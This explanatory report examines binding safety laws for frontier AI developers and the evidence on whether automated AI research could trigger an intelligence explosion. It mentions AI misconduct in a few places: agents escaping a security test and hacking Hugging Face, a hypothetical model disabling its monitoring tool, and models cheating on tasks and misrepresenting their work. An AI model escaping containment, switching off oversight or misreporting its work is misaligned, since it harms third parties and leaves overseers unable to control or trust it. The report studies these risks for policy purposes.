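# Binding safety requirements for developers of near-AGI systems: how they would work and whether they could be enforced

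## What a binding safety requirement is

A binding safety requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal duty on a developer, who faces a penalty or a government order for breaching it. It differs from a promise, which a company can make, rewrite or drop as it sees fit. The requirements discussed here would apply to the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. They cover the safety work that should accompany that training: testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft, monitoring what it does, and holding it back when the results are bad.

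The subject is urgent because AI systems inside those companies now write most of the code and do a growing share of the research behind the next generation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that this could speed up AI progress so much that ordinary lawmaking would fall behind, so governments must prepare their responses in advance. The paper's signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, two of the companies that such rules would bind.

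### The basic terms

A working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work, but there are many competing definitions. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades a system separately on how well it performs and on how wide a range of tasks it covers, and placed the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the same system can qualify as AGI under one definition and fail under another. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI, which more evidence about the model could not have settled. Many definitions come from the companies that sell the models and, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), end up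 closely fitted to whatever each company's own model does best. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI.

The definition of AGI matters in law because a statute that took effect "when a developer builds AGI" would probably produce years of litigation over whether that had happened, with the defendant holding most of the evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

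A near-AGI system is one at or close to the level of AGI, and especially one that can do much of the work of AI research. The ability to do AI research is the most important part of this definition. Chan and colleagues argue that companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it happens almost entirely on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies have unmatched data on how they do it themselves. So a system could be very bad at running a restaurant or a court case and still be near-AGI in the sense that matters here. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that to be very useful or very dangerous, an AI needs to surpass enough human abilities, but not necessarily all of them.

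A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general models. Researchers can list the companies by name, and one interview study discussed below limits the term to xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A list in a statute would soon be out of date, so lawmakers usually define the class by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take about 3,200 years on one chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second, or a little under twelve days on 100,000 such chips. Training compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and it gets less accurate every year because better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

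Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including for AI research, whether or not the company ever releases it. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists. Dave Kasten, quoted in the newsletter Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, said that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected developers or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for their own use. Opinion was more divided on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 people who took a clear position, half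 expected companies to keep the models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend. The most common reason given for secrecy was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public, not necessarily from government agencies, so a law would have to define the term more exactly.

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a stricter definition, in which the process at some point sustains itself without human intervention. The difference could matter to a regulator because, under the looser definition, an explosion could be well under way while people still approved every major decision. A rule that took effect only once human intervention was no longer needed would then come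 too late.

### From Good's conjecture to a research plan

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that a machine able to think would "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a passage included in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI (Muehlhauser, 2012). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, proposed a mechanism in a paper that appeared in 1966 (some writers date it to 1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.

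Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), but nobody did. He also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the process would then gradually stop. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, reframed the issue as one of returns, meaning how much further improvement a machine can gain by reinvesting the improvement it has just made. That question is still open, and critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet argue that diminishing returns will prevent an explosion.

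Companies are now trying to build AI that can improve itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. Anthropic says that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Pachocki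 says OpenAI steers its research towards self-improvement because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. He also says that this does not make a great acceleration the right choice for the field as a whole.

### Three kinds of rule

Rules for such work come in three kinds, and much of the public argument runs them together.

Voluntary commitments are the first. A company publishes its own safety framework, describing the dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them, or signs a joint pledge with a government. These documents can change what a company does. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) got out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it tightened its controls. But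 OpenAI alone decided whether to pause, for how long, and when the new controls were good enough, and no outsider could have forced it to decide differently.

The next type of requirement is a duty backed by penalties. The law sets out what the developer must do, but the developer doesn't need permission to proceed. If the authorities later find that it breached the duty, they can fine it, sue it or order it to change its practices. Most laws that apply to businesses work this way.

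The third kind requires a developer to satisfy the regulator and get a licence before it trains or deploys a model. A ban is the extreme case, in which nobody can get a licence. A bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is before Congress.

The second and third kinds are both binding. They differ mainly in what happens when the regulator doesn't know enough, which in this field will be most of the time. Under a penalty-backed duty, the developer can keep working until somebody shows a breach. Under a licence, the developer has to stop until the regulator knows enough to approve the work, and bears the cost of the delay. People who think a single mistake could be catastrophic will want the licence, while those who think regulators will mostly be slow and mistaken will want the duty, and both beliefs could be true.

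These categories can blur into one another. In its June 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI asked for compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models, but without giving the government any power to "approve or block deployments", according to Transformer. Such an evaluation is a duty, but adding one sentence to the statute to grant that power would make it a licence. The policy analyst Dean Ball raised the same worry about an executive order from President Trump that set up voluntary testing, which he called the groundwork for a licensing regime.

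### The parts of a binding regime

Putting a duty into law doesn't by itself make anyone do anything. A working regime needs six parts:

- coverage, which settles the developers, systems and uses that the rule applies to
- a duty definite enough that a court or regulator can tell when a developer has broken it
- detection, some means for outsiders to learn of a breach
- a penalty that costs more than the breach is worth
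- a power to stop work, for cases where a penalty would come too late
- reach over everyone who matters, including developers in other countries

A hypothetical case shows how much each part depends on the others. Suppose a developer called Alder finishes a model in March and decides not to sell it. By May the model writes nearly all of Alder's code, picks most of its experiments and interprets the results, while forty researchers approve the model's plans each morning. In June an engineer notices that the model has been switching off a monitoring tool that slowed its experiments. Alder's managers repair the tool, consider the matter closed and carry on.

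If the law covers only publicly released models, it does not apply to Alder. If it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, coverage depends on how Alder made this one, and an improvement to an older model that used little compute might fall below the threshold. If the law does cover the model, a duty to "take reasonable care" would leave the regulator arguing over whether repairing the tool was reasonable. A duty to follow the company's own safety framework may not help the regulator, because Alder wrote the framework and never mentioned monitoring tools.

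Suppose the law were more specific and required a developer to report any tampering with its monitoring and to take the model off research work until an outside reviewer had cleared it. Alder would plainly have broken that law, but the evidence would consist of logs on its own servers and the memories of perhaps a dozen employees. Chan and colleagues note more generally that much of the data governments would need exists only inside the companies. Without inspectors, compulsory records or staff who can safely speak up, even the more specific duty would not be binding in practice.

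Suppose that the engineer speaks up. The regulator fines Alder $10 million, and Alder pays because it expects the model to earn it billions. The managers would take a far larger fine seriously, but they would contest it, and by the time a court ruled eighteen months later, the model could have helped to design three successors. So the regulator needs to be able to halt the work in June. If the order named only that model, though, Alder could carry on with its next best one. When OpenAI put its Astra model under tighter security restrictions in August 2026, the computing power going to models of that class in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59.2% within a week. By OpenAI's own figures, other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

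Reach is last on the list, but it affects all the other items. If Alder has a close rival in a country without such a law, the regulator knows that ordering a halt may give that rival the lead. The regulator will therefore hesitate to use its legal power to order one, and Alder knows this.

Some parts of a binding requirement can make up for weakness in others. A developer that weighs a fine by its chance of getting caught will treat a one-in-ten chance of paying $1 billion much like a certain loss of $100 million, so better detection can partly substitute for a bigger fine. The power to halt work quickly can partly make up for slow courts. Nothing makes up for a failure of coverage or detection, because the regulator then either has no case or does not know that it has one. Both coverage and detection are harder to achieve for unreleased models.

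### Policy from 2023 to 2026

Governments began with the first kind of rule and have moved partway towards the second. In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. California enacted a law on frontier developers, SB 53, that September, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. By June 2026 Illinois had passed a bill, SB 315, and two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had published a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. The draft was heavily criticised over pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July, and *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft.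 By mid-September members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). As of 17 September, eleven had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 29 September six companies signed a new accord at the White House, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary.

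## How AI research could speed itself up, and the evidence

I. J. Good argued that better machines would build better machines, but he didn't estimate how quickly. Researchers have since turned his argument into an equation and estimated its main terms from data. The data are limited, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about a few numbers that only the AI companies could supply.

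### The software feedback loop

When a developer already uses its model for part of its research, a better model does more of the tasks, works faster and costs less to run, so the company gains research labour without hiring. The company uses that labour to improve its training methods, data and code, which makes the next model better again. Chan and colleagues concentrate on these software improvements because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once. Hardware improvements usually take years because they require new factories and data centres.

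Older technologies also have feedback loops. Faster chips run better chip-design programs, which help engineers design faster chips, but this did not lead to explosive progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that the difference is how much of the work the technology does. When human engineers do most of the designing, a better tool speeds up only a small part of the job. As AI systems take over more tasks, each improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

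Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier developers now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate starts from the roughly 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI could generate each day. It divides that by 500,000, which is about how many tokens models used on one benchmark of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would need about as much computing power as today's models, and it leaves no capacity for paying customers.

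Twenty million researchers would each make less progress than researchers in a small group, because they would get in each other's way and the easy ideas would run out.

### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software quality, roughly how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips.
- t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which software quality rises.
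- E is effective research labour, human and automated together.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed. Below 1, it less than doubles it, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0, a fixed workforce improves the software by the same percentage every year. The higher β is, the faster that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

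While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does all of it, doubling A lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting that into the equation gives dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c is k^λ. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^(λ−β).

As the software improves, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β, so the dividing line is r = 1. When r is above 1, the labour added by each improvement more than makes up for the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

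Chan and colleagues give an example based on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The example sets the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

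| Doubling | Months it takes | Months elapsed | Pace of progress at the end, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

In this example, progress passes ten times its starting pace about 17 months after full automation, which no company has reached. A year's worth of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, which matters for any law with deadlines of weeks or months. The example ignores any shortage of compute or data. The calculated pace would become infinite at about 19 months, so the model has to fail somewhere before then.

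The 17-month figure is sensitive to its inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slower estimate of software progress, a tripling each year, or a doubling about every 7.6 months. At that starting rate, the tenfold point would come after about 29 months. The value of λ is also unusually high. Economists normally keep it at or below 1 because of duplicated work, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains for the same equation. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold point would come after about 23 months. But if β stayed at 1.01 instead, r would be just below 1 and progress would not accelerate.

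### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three subfields. Their 90% credible intervals, the ranges that their method gives a 90% chance of containing the true value, are much wider: about 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies wholly above 1. If r were 0.73 and λ were 1, each doubling would take about 30% longer than the one before, so progress would keep slowing.

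The estimates may also be too high because they come from years when the companies' computing power was growing very fast. Researchers usually measure software progress as the improvement left after they subtract the effect of the extra compute, but some software ideas bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly outperforms older designs when a developer has a lot of compute, but its advantage is fairly small when the developer has little. So part of the improvement that the estimates attribute to ideas may have depended on the growing supply of chips. The same ideas would bring smaller gains in a software-driven explosion, because the stock of chips would stay roughly fixed.

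Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help as long as A is below T. Once A reaches T, further improvements add nothing until the developer gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading, in which researchers developed compute-hungry methods because they knew more compute was coming. If the supply had been fixed, they might have looked for and found different methods.

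Other errors could make the estimates of r too low. Most cover only pre-training (the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) and miss later improvements. The equation also treats a more capable model as a larger number of researchers, but one brilliant researcher may do what no number of mediocre ones could. The labour figures are crude, since Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. So r > 1 is plausible but far from established. Economists have tested equations of this kind on economies growing by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows how well they hold when research labour grows a hundredfold.

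### Compute for experiments

Even with r above 1, the loop could run short of compute, because researchers usually have to test their ideas by training models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine whether more thinking can replace more testing, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, a company short of compute can make up for it with more or better researchers, who choose and design their experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, each extra researcher sharing a fixed stock of chips adds less, and eventually almost nothing. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could already have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

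Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the companies' response shows how readily they substituted one for the other. Measured in raw compute, σ was 2.58, well above the level needed for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments had become more expensive because the largest models were growing so fast, and σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

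So the same 27 observations are either consistent with an explosion or nearly rule one out, depending on whether a company can learn enough about a large model from a small experiment. Chan and colleagues think the question is open. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve their extrapolations. More efficient algorithms don't get around the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion.

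The data are also too limited to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for each company's research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot.

### Data

Language models have learned mainly from text on the internet, and by one projection, after 2028 that supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly escaped this limit by having models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and learn from the results. The method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result improved. It suits biology much less, because experiments are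 slow, noisy and expensive.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI research needs only the narrow kind to speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration limited to coding, mathematics and similar work is more likely in the near term than general acceleration. A system could then rapidly transform a developer's research while the developer's public products improved at an ordinary pace.

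### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI does 90% of the research work instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed. Research then goes ten times faster, however many copies of the AI the company runs. To go a hundred times faster, the company has to cut the human share to 1%.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this problem into a growth model by separating efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more AI research work, from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. The model treats the tasks as complements, so while the human share stays fixed, adding more AI labour to the automated tasks helps less and less. The equation above can't show this because it assumes that AI already does every task.

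The human share would therefore have to keep falling quickly. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Tom Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes the bottleneck. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will be hardest or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

Progress may also be uneven within the automated part of research. If the low-level programs that run a model on its chips already operate at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly uses up the improvements it is good at finding, and progress then slows until it gets better at finding others. An outside observer could mistake a growth spurt for the start of an explosion.

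### Long training runs

The growth equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas a developer has to build a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each round of this takes the generation time. He proves that progress can become infinite by a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If one generation takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If there is any minimum generation time, only finitely many fit into any period, so progress stays finite however much each generation gains. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it crosses 1 at the same point as the r in this report.)

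Frontier training runs can take three months or more. In the worked example, the ninth doubling takes two weeks, so a three-month run would have to produce at least six doublings to keep pace. Developers could reduce this delay by continuing to improve an existing model instead of retraining it from scratch, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the run, but nobody knows how much either would help.

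Progress could still accelerate greatly even with a minimum generation time. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened the loop, settle into much faster but steady exponential growth, and then level off at some ceiling. His result casts doubt on the date at which the simple equation reaches infinity, which makes the last few rows of the table somewhat less reliable. He also warns that returns measured over a limited period cannot show whether a process will explode, so a company's recent figures cannot settle the question.

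### Automation inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI was already doing a lot of AI research by the middle of 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that models completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. At OpenAI, before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked, but by mid-August they were running for 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour. The median researcher there was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices.

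The speedup in the research itself is much harder to estimate. Anthropic found that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a note on Anthropic's figures, a researcher at the evaluation group METR (2026) gives some reasons, including that AI code may be wordier and that much of it may be code nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. OpenAI says that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but its supply of compute had also grown a lot. Runtime is a weak measure too, because an agent can run for a working day without making progress.

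Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people are generally poor judges of their own productivity.

Even an accurate figure for labour would not show how much faster AI as a whole was progressing, because progress also depends on compute. Anthropic put the overall gain "well short of" a doubling and estimated that a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or around 40 times if staff really were four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strongly doubts this and guesses that five times would be enough. The METR researcher guesses 3.5 times and thinks this could happen within a year or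 so. The three figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they differ by a factor of more than ten, enough to determine whether the current gains are minor or most of the way to a doubling.

Tests of research skill give a clearer picture of what the models can do. The models do best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its best model achieved about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written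 the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Choosing what to try next is harder, and there is less evidence that models can do it. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. Another model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The figure for the best model five months earlier was 51%. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, which raises the models' scores, so the improvement between models is more informative than the 64% itself. If the trend continued, it would somewhat weaken the compute objection, because a system that learned more from each experiment would need fewer of them.

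The models still have serious weaknesses. Chan and colleagues report that they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work, which is a major fault in a system that would have to judge its own improvements. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to finish. Models that score well on benchmarks also don't always make people more productive in real work.

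Similarly, OpenAI's internal records show that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced. Anthropic argues, however, that most progress in AI comes from trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with great ideas arriving years apart. If so, AI could greatly speed up research without ever acquiring good judgement, although people would remain the bottleneck described above.

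### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close the companies are to a self-sustaining acceleration, one that would continue without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion driven by software would need at least that. Their condition for it is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

The first number is the return to research, which is the same ratio as r. They set it at about 1 because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both been growing roughly threefold a year. The second is how much capability rises when software gets more efficient. They put it at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third is how much research effort rises when capability does, and there is almost no direct evidence on it. For the product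 of the three to exceed 1, the third must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI to engineers. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs, and the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

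That margin is less reassuring than it looks. Nine per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the newest models may add more per point. The threshold also depends on r, and falls to about 11% a point if r is 1.39, the average from the worked example, instead of 1. But the calculation may overstate the effect, because it assumes that the staff survey is accurate and that a gain in people's output is a gain in all research effort, including compute. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better estimates would need figures that the companies have mostly not published, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents.

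### What researchers expect

AI researchers have long been divided over whether AI could sharply accelerate technological progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers about the argument that, once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave this argument a 41% to 60% chance of being broadly correct, as in earlier surveys going back to 2016.

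Field and colleagues looked for the reasons behind such answers. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found researchers through published work on self-improvement, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The others came from the wider industry and non-profit organisations.

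Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Participants discussed compute in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate.

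The clearest split was between researchers at frontier developers, who mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, and academics, who more often thought it would take a breakthrough. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crank. Company researchers have the best view of the evidence, but they also have the strongest reasons to interpret it in one direction. Sceptics pointed out that the companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers admitted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies.

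The sample was small and not random, and Field and colleagues used an AI model to sort the participants' positions into categories. The interviews also took place before most of the measurements described above. One participant imagined a future coding tool that would make him five times faster, and about six months later Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at fourfold.

In August 2025 METR asked forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop from CSET, a Georgetown University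 research centre, also found experts split on how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but concluded that the possibility justified preparing for one immediately.

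## The argument for binding rules before the acceleration

An intelligence explosion is possible but far from established, so the case for legislating now has to work under that uncertainty. It has five premises:

1. An acceleration is likely enough to plan for.
2. Its worst harms would fall on people outside the companies, and some could be irreversible.
3. Competition leads each developer to do less safety work than all of them would prefer.
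4. Voluntary promises do not change that incentive.
5. A law passed after the acceleration began would come too late.

Someone could accept most of these premises and still reject the conclusion. For example, a law would be unnecessary if developers' voluntary promises worked, and governments could wait for better evidence if they could legislate quickly enough.

### A chance worth preparing for

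The forecasts described above range from 8% to 60%, though they concern different events. Even 8% is a high chance of something this serious, given that people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

But a chance of disaster doesn't justify every precaution. A rule is worth having, roughly, if p × s × L is greater than C, where p is the chance of a dangerous acceleration, s is the share of the expected loss that the rule would prevent, L is the loss and C is the cost of the rule. If p is 8% and s is 10%, the rule is worth up to 0.8% of the loss. If nobody can enforce the rule, s is close to zero and the rule is worth almost nothing, however large L is. Advocates of binding rules tend to argue about p and L, but their case also requires a reasonably high s.

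### Who would bear the harm

Chan and colleagues expect some of the harm to come from dangers that grow faster than the defences against them. AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and ship the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. As people do less of the research, they could also lose the expertise to notice faults in AI systems, and a faulty system could pass its faults on to the successors it designs. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might strike first.

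Most of the people at risk have no contract with a developer and no say in its decisions. The developer's owners can lose only what they invested. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a Reuters report on Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale. The company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders would profit if things went well but would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe.

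Some of these harms would also be permanent. A regulator can order a carmaker to recall a car, but nobody can recall an AI system running on computers they can't find. Engineers usually make technology safer by learning from accidents, which doesn't work when the accident can't be undone.

The outcome might be much milder. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything else, that physical experiments and supply chains would still take time, and that AI could speed up safety research too. These considerations make the worst harms less likely, but the same people would suffer them if they happened.

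### Competition and safety work

Competition can lead developers to do too little safety work. In an invented example, the developer Alder and its rival Birch compete for a market worth $20 billion. If they do equal amounts of safety work, they split the market evenly. If only one cuts its safety work, it releases its model first and takes $15 billion, leaving $5 billion for the other. Full safety work costs each developer $2 billion. Each developer that cuts safety work creates a risk of an accident that would discredit the whole industry, at an expected cost of $3 billion to each company.

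| Invented profits, in billions of dollars | Birch does full safety work | Birch cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder does full safety work** | Alder 8, Birch 8 | Alder 0, Birch 12 |
| **Alder cuts safety work** | Alder 12, Birch 0 | Alder 4, Birch 4 |

If Birch does full safety work, Alder earns 12 by cutting its own safety work and 8 by doing it in full. If Birch cuts, Alder earns 4 by cutting too and nothing by doing the full work. Alder therefore cuts whatever Birch does, and Birch reasons the same way. Each earns 4, when each would have earned 8 if both had done full safety work.

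Now suppose a law gives any developer that cuts its safety work an expected penalty of $5 billion, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Cutting alone now earns 7 instead of 12, which is less than 8. If both cut, each loses 1, so either would do better by switching to full safety work and earning nothing. Full safety work is now the best choice whatever the other company does, and each earns 8 without paying any fine. An expected penalty of $3 billion would have changed nobody's choice. (How large a real fine would have to be is a separate problem.)

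The table counts only the gains and losses of the two companies. If most of the damage from an accident fell on outsiders, the expected cost to each company might be $0.5 billion instead of $3 billion. Each would then earn $9 billion if both cut safety work, compared with $8 billion if both did it in full. An agreement between the companies would not protect the public, because neither would want the safer outcome. There would still be a case for a law even if the companies stopped competing.

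Real incentives may favor safety more than those in the table. Customers and staff might leave a company that cut corners, which could lower its payoff from cutting corners alone to 7 even without a fine. Each company would then do full safety work as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Reliable inspections could provide that trust, and so achieve much of what a penalty does.

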